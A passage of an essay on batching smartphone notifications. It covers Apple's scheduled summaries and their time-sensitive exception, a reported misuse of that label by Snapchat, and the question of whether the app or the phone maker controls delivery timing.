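The gaps between batches are 5, 5 and 14 hours. A fraud alert, a message from a child's school or a prompt meant to reach a smoker before the next cigarette would be useless after a wait that long. Batching would stop betting companies from choosing when to reach people, but it would also stop health apps that rely on good timing.

The phone therefore needs exceptions, and someone has to decide what qualifies. Since 2021, Apple has offered scheduled notification summaries on iPhones at times the owner picks, but notifications that an app marks as time-sensitive still arrive at once. Bits of Freedom found that Snapchat used this label falsely, which would defeat the batching. Apple could check the labels more strictly, but it would then be deciding which of its competitors' messages are urgent while also sending notifications for its own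 services.

A phone's maker also knows more than most apps about when the owner wakes, moves and picks up the phone. The maker has little opportunity to use that knowledge if the owner sets the batch times. But if the phone's software learns when to deliver each batch, the phone controls the timing instead of the app, and an auditor would need the phone maker's delivery log rather than the app's.
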